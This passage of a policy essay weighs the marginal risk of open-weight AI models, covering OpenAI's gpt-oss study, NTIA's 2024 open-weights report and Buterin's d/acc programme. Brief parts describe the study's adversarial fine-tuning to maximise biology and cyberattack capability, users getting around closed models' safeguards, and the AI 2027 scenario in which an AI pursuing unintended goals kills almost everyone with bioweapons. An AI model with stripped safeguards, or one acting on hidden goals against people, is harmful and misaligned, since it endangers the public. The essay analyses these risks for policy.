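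The baselines are uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed models are safe, because users can get around their safeguards. If doing so raised attackers' success rate with the closed model from 11% to 15%, the advantage of keeping the new model closed would shrink from 5 percentage points to 1.

Percentages can mislead here too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Success rates also don't account for the number of attempts. If the new model raises the success rate from 14% to 16% and is so easy to use that attempts double from 100 to 200, successes rise from 14 to 32.

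Developers use different baselines and do not always say which. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found this inconsistency in the safety policies of major developers. Some compare a new model with a world without modern AI, and others compare it with the most dangerous models already available. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds two more possible baselines: human performance on the same task and the developer's own previous model.

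The choice can affect how carefully a company behaves. GovAI reports that some companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Google DeepMind argues in its policy that if comparable public models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this passage, objects that this reasoning ties safety standards to whatever the industry is doing.

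### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed public example of a developer estimating marginal risk before an open release. It assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could adapt gpt-oss but not train a similar model from scratch. The researchers altered gpt-oss to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks, then compared the altered versions with models that people could already use.

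The open comparison models were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The main closed model was OpenAI's own o3. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to estimate the most an attacker might get out of the public version. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

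In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on all the others. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but often by a small margin. On long written questions about creating biological threats, it was within the margin of error of the other three open models. Both the altered and unaltered versions were clearly ahead of those models on a new test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran separate tests and found the altered model about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of the DeepSeek model.

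No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any cyberattack test. None of the models, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, although Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that it might add a small amount of biological capability.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with rival open models that they had not altered, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But their training data and tools were limited, and a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. They also measured added risk only by test scores, although a model that is cheaper or easier to run could attract more attackers without scoring any higher.

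The study compares one AI model with others, as in the bottom row of the invented table. The human expert scores it includes for some tests show how close the model comes to an expert, not how much it would help a beginner who already has a search engine. The study's evidence is therefore relevant to whether withholding gpt-oss would have prevented much harm, but not to how dangerous the existing models already were.

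Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any single large jump. If progress continued at a similar pace, they expected that even small open models might one day reach "High". To keep releases safe, they called for new ways to prevent harmful modification and for broader investment in society's resilience. This is closer to the view that restrictions and defences depend on each other than to the claim that defences can replace restrictions. However, the restrictions they had in mind were technical safeguards within the model rather than legal limits on publishing it.

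### The rising baseline

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that small increases can add up. If analysts compare each new model with the best one already available, every release raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases each raise the total risk by 5%, the total rises by about 63% (1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63).

| Release | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
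|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |

A rule that blocked any release adding more than 10% to the risk would let through ten releases that each added 10% or less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can compound even when each looks acceptable.

The problem gets worse when several developers are involved. Suppose existing open models give attackers a 14% chance of success, and three companies each have a new model that would raise it to 16%. Each company can truthfully say that withholding its model alone would achieve nothing, because attackers would use one of the other two. But if all three withheld their models, the rate would stay at 14%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* anticipated a version of this problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

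A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* more bluntly calls the idea an excuse for building dangerous systems. Its example is a hypothetical laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Other careless laboratories do not make that one safer. A second such laboratory would raise the chance of a lab-caused pandemic within a year from about 11% to about 21%.

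The analogy works better for accidents than for misuse. A second careless laboratory is a second source of leaks, whereas a second model of equal ability gives an attacker little that the first did not. A developer can therefore be right that its model's marginal risk of misuse is small, but the three-company example shows why this is a poor basis for public policy. A general rule can affect many releases at once, so a government should compare a future with the rule to a future without it. In the example, the rule's benefit would be the full two points if it applied to all three companies, but zero if one were in Beijing and published anyway.

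Supporters of the framework can reply that the baseline includes defences, which also improve. If each release raises the risk by 5%, defences that then cut it by 4.8% before the next release will return it to its original level. Over ten releases, defences would have to cut the risk by a combined 39%. The objection is therefore strongest where models improve quickly and defences slowly. The reply assumes, as the substitution claim does, that defences will arrive in time and that somebody will pay for them.

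Another reply is to keep the baseline constant. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate how often an attack would happen and succeed without any language model, then estimates how much the use of language models adds. Because the baseline doesn't change, ten small increases are counted together as one large increase.

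A fixed baseline can produce odd decisions if a government uses it to approve individual releases. In the invented example, existing open models already raise the success rate by 4 points over web search. If a government forbade any model that raised it by more than 3 points, it would block a new model that merely matched the existing ones, even though this would change nothing for attackers. If existing models already pose too much risk, the better response is to spend more on defences, because no restriction can recall those models.

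Cumulative limits combine the two measures. A government could allow small increases in risk until the total had risen by, say, 25% from a fixed starting point, and then require a full review before any further release. In the table, the fifth release would trigger the review. The limit has to be low enough to leave room for error, because a release cannot be undone if it turns out worse than expected. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises setting limits where harm would be "substantial" rather than "severe", especially for models whose developers intend to publish the weights.

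Such a limit must also be set before anyone knows which model will reach it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows established risk standards in choosing criteria during planning, before the analysis. A company that compares itself with its latest competitor in effect chooses a new criterion with each release.

The most developed revision so far is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), which Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. They keep the comparison with existing models and add tests of the worst an attacker could do with an altered version of the model. They also ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the point at which a release becomes unsafe.

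Under their scheme, the amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them gets the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, and one well below them gets a lighter check. This brings back part of the rising-baseline problem, because a model "well below the frontier" in 2027 may be more capable than any model that existed in 2025. The periodic review is meant to catch such cases, but it only works if developers carry it out and are willing to stop publishing. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, a gap that Kapoor and colleagues found nearly three years earlier.

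Tse and colleagues also make society's defences part of the threshold. They assess the danger from what a model can do, who might misuse it and where people will run it, then compare that danger with what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year could become acceptable later if DNA screening or cyber defences improve. Defensive investment therefore directly affects release decisions, and holding a model back remains an option.

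A release threshold based on society's resilience is hard to apply because societies differ in how much harm they can absorb, and published weights reach all of them. A country with good hospitals and well-maintained software might cope with a model that would do serious damage in a country with neither. A developer that applies the threshold has to decide which countries' resilience to use.

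## The 2024 NTIA report on open weights

Governments, like developers, can set release thresholds. In July 2024 NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the federal government not to restrict open weights yet, but to work out in advance what evidence would justify restrictions. Supporters of the substitution claim can cite parts of this advice, but NTIA also wanted to keep restrictions as an option and said little about who would build or pay for defences.

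### The executive order and the consultation

Section 4.6 of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and then send the president a report with policy recommendations. NTIA opened the consultation on 26 February 2024 by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), with comments due by 27 March. The agency received 332 comments and held two public events.

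Commenters disagreed sharply. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, compared the issue to past disputes over encryption and argued that restrictions would slow innovation without reducing the risk. The Center for AI Policy, in *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), asked the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and to get better at predicting when such models would arrive. CNAS (2024), a think tank that works on national security, raised concerns that safeguards can be removed and that a release cannot be reversed. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) reports that the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open software, found broad support for open models across the comments. This is weak evidence of what the public or experts in general think, because people chose whether to comment.

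The order also limited NTIA's review to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. NTIA acknowledged in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that size is a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of tests with about a ninth of the parameters. Some biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins or DNA, have only hundreds of millions of parameters. The models that people use to fake sexual images of real people are also too small to count, although Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk in this case. NTIA therefore concluded little about some of the models with the clearest evidence of harm.

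### Three options

NTIA weighed restricting weights, monitoring models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

Restrictions could range from staged release to a ban on publishing certain models. Supporters argued that restrictions would make it harder to adapt a model trained on biological data to give advice on weapons, and would stop rival countries from building on American work. NTIA expected restrictions to slow safety research and thought they might push talent and investment abroad. Developers in other countries could publish regardless, and some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights. NTIA thought restricting only narrow classes of models might avoid some of these problems.

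Monitoring would let people keep using open models while officials hired staff, learned how to test models and worked out which risks were real. It would also be expensive for the government, because AI affects many departments, and it would burden companies, especially small ones. NTIA warned that a badly run monitoring programme could spend public money without reducing the risk much.

The government could accept openness by leaving developers alone, or promote it through subsidies or favourable purchasing rules. This approach would burden developers least, but NTIA objected that it would leave officials less able to understand new dangers or respond to them.

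NTIA listed extra government spending on cyber defence among the possible drawbacks of both monitoring and openness, neither of which involves a restriction. Supporters of the substitution claim present such spending as the better alternative to a restriction.

### The recommendation

In its report, NTIA advised the government not to restrict the weights of dual-use foundation models "at this time", but to monitor their risks actively and preserve the option of restricting certain classes of model later. A fact sheet that NTIA (2024) issued the same day limited the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

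NTIA took this position because the evidence in July 2024 was not enough to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that "restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". In practice, this puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. NTIA also set a high bar for changing course, saying that officials should consider intervening once a model's marginal risks "substantially outweigh" its marginal benefits.

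The finding rested partly on what models could do in 2024. NTIA stated that no model at the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, partly because hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years without AI. Applying either judgement to 2026 models requires newer evidence.

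NTIA recognised that evidence of a serious danger might appear only after the dangerous model was in circulation, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. It nonetheless opposed an immediate ban, partly because researchers learn about the risks by working with open models. Instead, it proposed looking for warning signs in closed models first.

### Collect, evaluate, act

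The first of the plan's three steps is to collect evidence. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of the most advanced closed models, and to require them where it had the legal authority, because open models tend to gain the same abilities later. It also asked officials to define which models should be tested before their developers release the weights, and to publish the results as far as possible. Agencies would do their own research and fund outside work on the risks and ways to reduce them.

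Officials would then organise this evidence into a portfolio of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk they would choose one or more indicators, each with a threshold, and a set of possible responses. An indicator could measure something about the model, such as its ability to act on the outside world, or about society, such as how easily people can buy a material an attacker would need.

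The second step is to evaluate the evidence against those thresholds. NTIA advised against relying on a single measure of a model's capability, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, because better methods keep making such measures obsolete. It listed ten factors to consider together, including the training data, the number of people using the model, and its results on particular tasks. The evaluation would need lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers.

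The third step is to act if a risk has crossed its threshold. Officials should then consider the responses they listed beforehand. These include restricting weights, but officials are not obliged to restrict anything.

NTIA admitted that the government lacked "the capacity to monitor and effectively respond to many of the risks". Much of the plan was therefore a request to build that capacity. Without it, the government would have no good way to know when a risk had crossed a threshold, and the recommended policy would be hard to distinguish in practice from accepting openness, which NTIA had rejected.

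### The policymaking runway

As part of the second step, officials would track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time it takes for a capability of leading closed models to appear in open ones. Restrictions work best during this period, before anyone can download a model that has the capability.

Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous capability in January and an open model matches it in October, giving officials nine months to respond (all figures here are invented). If they need two months to notice the capability, three to evaluate it and six to make a rule, the rule will be two months late. If agreeing on a threshold and a response beforehand cut the rulemaking to three months, they would finish a month early. This is the practical argument for setting thresholds early, even for dangers that may never appear.

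NTIA estimated only that open models would catch up within "months or years". By early 2026, the gap on prominent benchmarks was less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A short gap makes waiting for conclusive evidence more dangerous, though it does not prove that a restriction is justified.

The lead time also depends on officials knowing when it starts. If a company keeps a capable model for its own staff, the government may lose months before it learns that the capability exists. Some open models have no closed predecessor, so they come with no lead time. For example, a university group could publish a biology model with an ability that no commercial chatbot has. NTIA accepted that closed models are only one source of early warning.

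### The weapon scenario

An appendix uses one risk to show how the three steps fit together. The risk is that AI models let more people build a weapon, and in smaller teams, which makes an attack by someone inside the country more likely. This differs from the risk of expert scientists inventing deadlier weapons.

NTIA used two indicators. The first is how much training a person still needs to build the weapon with a model's help, ranging from a doctorate to no special training. The second is how hard the materials are to get, ranging from buying through heavily regulated suppliers to buying at a local shop. To measure these, experts would try to get dangerous help from the best open and closed models and check whether a model could suggest materials that are easier to buy than the usual ones.

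Officials would then look up the two results in a grid. The version below replaces NTIA's numbers with labels for the possible responses. "Weights" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for particular classes of model. "Materials" means restricting particular materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who adapt closed models with, for example, biological data.

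| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
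| Specialist supplier, lightly regulated | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavily regulated | Weights | Weights | Nothing | Nothing |

Restricting weights and restricting materials each appear in 11 of the 16 cells. Both appear in nine cells, so in those cases officials could restrict the materials instead of the weights.

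The bottom row is the most relevant to the substitution claim. Suppose a model lets someone with a master's degree build the weapon from lightly regulated materials. Officials could restrict either the weights or the materials. If they regulate the materials heavily, the case moves to the bottom row, where the recommendation is to do nothing further, so the defence has replaced the restriction. Now suppose the model is good enough to help an average adult. Heavy regulation of the materials again moves the case to the bottom row, but the only response left there is to restrict models. There are so many more potential attackers that the same defence can no longer replace the restriction.

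NTIA stated that the template illustrates how a decision might work and does not recommend particular thresholds or responses. The grid leaves out most of the defences that could matter after an attack begins, such as early detection and vaccines. A fuller version might give officials another choice in the two cells where the only remaining options are restrictions on models.

### Defences in the report

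NTIA grouped its defensive measures under "other risk mitigation measures", in the part of the plan about acting on evidence. It intended them for cases where restrictions on weights are "not justified or legally permissible". Officials could still use them if a model's marginal risk stayed below the threshold, or if a court ruled that the government could not restrict its weights.

Most of these measures apply downstream of the weights, at a later point on the path from model to harm. If a model helps people make dangerous objects, the government could restrict the materials needed to make them. Email companies could improve their filters for scams aimed at particular people, and online platforms could remove more illegal content. NTIA also suggested making the systems that AI might damage more robust and resilient, for example by limiting the reach of disinformation campaigns and supporting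 victims of harm from AI-generated content. It gave no budget or timetable for these measures and did not estimate how much harm they would prevent.

Still, NTIA wrote that downstream measures will reduce risk most effectively in many cases, and it told officials to consider for each risk whether such a measure would work better than restricting weights. Someone who prefers better email filters to a ban on language models as an answer to scams can fairly cite this passage. But it does not support ruling out restrictions for every risk, because NTIA told officials in the same plan to keep them available.

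Supporters of the substitution claim can also cite NTIA on the drawbacks of restrictions and the value of open models to defenders. But NTIA added that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, so open weights are only one contributor to defense.

NTIA offers weaker support for the claim that publishing weights adds little risk. It found too little evidence of added risk, which is different from finding that the added risk is low. It also did not try to show that defences would be ready before attackers learned to use a new model, or that anyone would fund them. Most of the new spending it asked for would go on monitoring. A laboratory that tests models can warn the government about a danger, but somebody must still act on the warning to stop an attack.

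NTIA's position is therefore closest to the modest conclusion that a government should hold off on restrictions for now and adopt them later if necessary. Even that comparison slightly overstates NTIA's support for defences, because NTIA proposed to wait for better evidence rather than to try defences and see whether they worked. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accurately summarises NTIA's advice, which was that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions but the government should build the capacity to monitor and act as models improve.

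### Responses

NTIA (2024) headed its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", a stronger endorsement of openness than the report's finding. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) contrasts this public support for open source with the report, which recognises both risks and benefits. Alan Davidson, who led the agency, told the Associated Press that it took "a more balanced view" than the previous year's debate, which had concentrated on long-term dangers. O'Brien (2024), in *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*, also noted that JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, had voiced strong support for open-source AI, so openness had backers in both parties before the change of government.

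Groups that favour open models welcomed the report but read it differently. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* (2024) quotes both halves of the finding on evidence and supports the plan to fund research and expertise. The Center for Democracy & Technology also kept close to the original wording, telling MeriTalk that there was "not yet enough evidence of novel risks" to warrant new restrictions. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, emphasised one half of the finding, crediting NTIA with concluding that concrete evidence does not support many of the supposed justifications for restrictions. That is accurate but incomplete, because NTIA also found the evidence for permanent openness insufficient.

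In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, disputed the idea that the agency had merely chosen to "wait and see". He pointed out that NTIA had asked the government to invest in the staff and infrastructure to detect harms and respond to them. On this reading, the value of the recommendation depends on that investment. Venzke also wanted the government to enforce existing civil rights law against harmful uses of AI, and to prohibit uses whose harms could not be reduced.

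Some of the criticism came from enthusiasts for open AI. From the New World's *Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be* praised the weapon scenario for recognising that making a weapon is often harder than learning how to make one. But it saw no scientific basis for defining dangerous models by their number of parameters, a weakness NTIA had partly conceded. It also asked whether, in the grid's third row, restricting information would work better than changing the supply chain. That row already lets officials choose to restrict materials, so the objection is stronger against the bottom row, where materials are already heavily regulated and the grid lists no other defence.

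Those who wanted restrictions got part of what they asked for. The Center for AI Policy's two main recommendations in the consultation were to develop better monitoring and forecasting, and to keep high-risk weights from becoming widely available. NTIA's plan was similar to the first. NTIA did not adopt the second, but it left the government free to do so later.

### What became of the monitoring

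President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. The revocation left NTIA's nonbinding recommendations in place but ended some of the work they relied on. NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter cites the order's provision for collecting the results of developers' safety tests as a step towards better evidence. It also recommends that the government continue a drive to hire AI specialists that the order had launched.

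NTIA pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which planned to test leading models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and testing continued. That autumn CAISI published an evaluation comparing several DeepSeek models with American ones on capability, cost and security. NIST's later rating of Zhipu's newest model is part of the same work.

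Comparisons between open and closed models help officials estimate how long they have before open models catch up, as NTIA wanted. But CAISI tested the DeepSeek models only after their weights were public, when it was too late to restrict them. Officials can still use such a test to learn what defenders now face and how soon the next open model might match closed ones.

The voluntary testing framework of August 2026, which leaves out open models, follows another part of the plan. By testing closed models before release, officials can learn what open models may be able to do some months later. The framework does not include the criteria NTIA separately requested for identifying which open models need testing before publication.

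It is unclear whether any agency ever set thresholds of the kind NTIA described. To set one, officials would have to name a risk, choose an indicator, state the value at which they would reconsider the policy, and list the responses they would then consider. A model evaluation alone does not do this, even if it ranks models precisely. An agency may have set thresholds in secret, particularly for weapons, but then developers would not know when a release might become unacceptable, and outsiders could not check whether a model had crossed a threshold.

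The research NTIA wanted was also slow to appear. Six months after NTIA's report, the *International AI Safety Report* found that most research still did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. An official who cites NTIA to justify today's support for open weights would also need to show which risks the government is monitoring and what result would lead it to restrict a model.

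## Defensive accelerationism

NTIA treated defences as one possible response among several. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made them the centre of a political programme he calls d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that favour defence and spread power. His essays contain arguments for both open weights and better defences, but he also wants to slow down the most powerful AI, partly because defences take time to build.

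### Four fields of defence

Buterin set out the programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in praise of technology and markets. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm and thinks that delaying progress by even a decade is extremely harmful. But he argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone will not lead to the right direction. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels improved so much because people deliberately funded them for decades.

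He wants to move towards technologies that make people easier to protect and harder to attack, which he divides into four fields. Two deal with the physical world, one at large scales and the other at small scales. The other two deal with information, and he separates them by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

| Field | Typical threat | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
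| Macro-physical | Wars and disasters that cut off supplies | Satellite internet in Ukraine, tools for living without long supply chains |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filtering, testing of wastewater, vaccines that can be made locally |
| Cyber | Break-ins, where the culprit is clearly in the wrong | Security chips in phones, browsers that isolate each application, cryptography |
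| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people may dispute who is at fault | Prediction markets, reader corrections that appear only if people across the political spectrum approve them |

Most of these count as defensive investment. Buterin admits that "defence" is a stretch for some of the information tools, which mainly help well-meaning people reach agreement. When he praises open source in this essay, he often means vaccines and security software rather than AI weights.

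He also argues that free societies do better where defence is easy. Switzerland can leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. The highland peoples of Zomia, in Southeast Asia, stayed independent of nearby states for similar reasons, whereas the open Eurasian steppe had the opposite effect. Technology can make defence easier too. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease, and if software is secure, police have less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers.

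The geographical examples illustrate this claim but do little to prove it, because mountainous Afghanistan lacks a liberal government and the flat Netherlands has one. The argument about vaccines and software is more persuasive because each defence would make a specific coercive policy less necessary.

The political claim matters for open weights because a release restriction lets a central authority control who gets a technology. Buterin's worry about concentrated power is therefore a reason against restrictions even when they prevent some harm. In the two-factor model, it would add to the downsides of a restriction, though by how much is hard to say.

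### Relation to other movements

"D/acc" is a play on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technological progress in general to go faster. Buterin shares some of its concerns, such as slow drug approvals, but is uneasy about its enthusiasm for military technology. He thinks that enthusiasm makes sense only if the strongest country will reliably be on the right side. He describes d/acc as a more selective kind of e/acc.

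His follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), also criticises people who want to decentralise AI but pay too little attention to defence. Their approach might prevent a dictatorship by whichever group they fear. But if attacking remains easier than defending, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking power as a protector and never giving it up. This criticism applies to anyone who would publish powerful models and assume that defences will follow.

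An older idea, differential technological development, is closer to d/acc. It recommends advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The idea comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Buterin calls d/acc a rebranding of it with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He also keeps its less popular part, writing in 2023 that society should discourage technologies that favour offence.

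It is often unclear which technologies are defensive. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive. Nielsen (2023) also observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that someone can kill people by withholding a vaccine, but that does not make the vaccine a weapon. General-purpose AI models are even harder to classify because they serve both attackers and defenders.

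### Superintelligence and the balance of power

Buterin treats superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as a separate problem that his four fields do not solve. In 2023 he polled people on social media about whether they would prefer one organisation to control highly advanced AI with a ten-year lead, or everyone to wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven. Buterin conceded that the polls were small. Nielsen added that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so their dislike of central control is unsurprising.

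Based on the polls, Buterin asked whether people might prefer a ban on extremely advanced AI research, together with a requirement to make the permitted models open source. He was asking what would be popular and had not worked out a proposal, but his question shows that he thought openness could be combined with strict limits.

He also doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Ethereum's developers had worked hard to stop any one program from dominating their network, but the leading program's share only fell from over 70% to under 45%. Many markets tend towards monopoly, and an AI that can improve itself might pull ahead very quickly.

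In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained how the shape of AI progress affects a developer's lead. If two developers' capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. If growth is faster than exponential, even a small lead widens in relative terms. Suppose that capability *x* grows at a rate of *x*<sup>2</sup>, so that doubling *x* quadruples the rate. Starting from *x*<sub>0</sub>, capability at time *t* is 1/(1/*x*<sub>0</sub> − *t*). The table shows, in invented units, a developer that starts 10% ahead.

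| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

If progress follows this pattern, defenders using an open model slightly behind the best closed one may do well for years and then fall too far behind to catch up. If growth stays exponential, the same open model remains useful. Buterin's later case for sharing technology depends heavily on keeping the gap small.

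### Harms that allow no second attempt

Nielsen liked much of d/acc but raised an objection that applies to any programme based on defence. People have usually dealt with dangerous technologies through what he calls a governance feedback loop, in which they notice the damage and work harder on a response as it gets worse, as they did with the treaties that protect the ozone layer. D/acc would strengthen this loop.

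But the loop helps only if society survives long enough to learn from the damage. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make once somebody knew how. Nobody knows whether any exist. If they do, he thinks the only sensible way to govern them is not to discover them, and d/acc does not explain how to avoid discovering them. In a world without them, he finds d/acc very sensible.

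In the two-factor model, a recipe for ruin is a threat with an enormous potential loss *L* and defences *d* close to zero. A restriction that prevented even a small share of the loss would therefore be very valuable. Restricting open weights might not work, however, because a closed model, or a scientist without any model, might find the same recipe. The model also implies that a good record against ordinary threats would be weak evidence that society could withstand this one.

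Buterin has at most a partial answer, which is that nobody can keep people ignorant for long without intolerable control. In 2023 he wrote that someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government can detect and stop every small group working on its own computers, and he finds such a government frightening too. His argument makes permanent restrictions unattractive, but it does not give society a defence against a recipe for ruin.

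### Short timelines

Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They argued that there is time to build good defences if strong AI is 50 years away, but that if it is three years away, with superintelligence three years after that, society also has to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin admitted that his first essay had only made vague appeals not to build risky kinds of superintelligence. In the January 2025 follow-up, he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the deadline perhaps five years away.

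Buterin began with two reasons to be careful about AI safety rules, though he took neither as a reason to do nothing. First, rules tend to fit the technology of the day. California's failed bill SB-1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin rejected the complaint that it threatened open source, because even Meta's Llama 3 was probably below the threshold. But he objected that training cost was already becoming a poor measure, since DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. Second, he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

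Buterin first proposes letting people harmed by AI sue. He would start with users' liability, because users decide what a model does and because holding them liable puts less pressure on developers to close their models or check every customer's identity. But a user may be anonymous or unable to pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend some liability to developers and to deployers, the companies that offer a model as a service.

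This extension is weakest for open-weight models, because there is no deployer when someone downloads the weights and runs them at home. Buterin considered the gap manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed anyway. That view was easier to accept in January 2025 than after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. He also described liability as a tax on control, under which a developer that keeps control of its product must use some of that control for public purposes. On this view, a developer that gives up control by publishing its weights is less liable, even though it can no longer stop misuse.

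His more unusual suggestion is to make the owners and operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. If an AI broke into a laboratory's DNA synthesiser and made a pathogen, the victims could sue the laboratory. This regulation would give every owner of a vulnerable machine a reason to invest in securing it, whether the attacking model was open or closed.

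The owner's assets limit its incentive to prevent an attack. Suppose a laboratory has $50 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that does $10 billion of damage. Preventing the attack would be worth $100 million a year to society but only $500,000 a year to the laboratory, which can't lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover the worst pandemics.

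If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. A training run that takes three months would take 30 months on a tenth of the chips and 25 years on a hundredth. Governments could prepare by registering industrial AI hardware and verifying its location. A more advanced version would put a chip in each machine that lets it run only if three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties, approve every week. The approvals would cover all machines or none, so nobody could exempt military hardware.

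The scheme would exempt consumer hardware. Buterin considers this an advantage because governments would not need to put kill switches in people's laptops, but it also means that small open models already in circulation would keep working. The pause would mainly stop companies from training new models and running the largest existing ones. Because all three bodies have to approve, any one of them could halt industrial AI worldwide, so a pause would be easy to start and might be hard to end.

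Buterin calls both liability and the compute pause "temporary stopgaps". He expects a laptop to be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do now, so limits on large machines cannot last. They are meant to give people time to build cyber, biological and information defences.

Buterin therefore does not support the claim that defence alone is enough. He prefers defence as the permanent solution, but when he accepts short timelines for the sake of argument, he adds a pause far more drastic than any restriction the US government has considered for open weights. He does not endorse release restrictions either, so an advocate of licensing open weights would need a separate argument. His pause would limit the training and running of AI rather than the publication of weights, and he designed it for superintelligence rather than for a criminal with a downloaded model.

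### The reply to *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 pursues goals its developers never intended and kills almost everyone in 2030 by spreading a dozen silent biological weapons, then triggering them with a chemical spray. In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Buterin objected that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029 in the same scenario.

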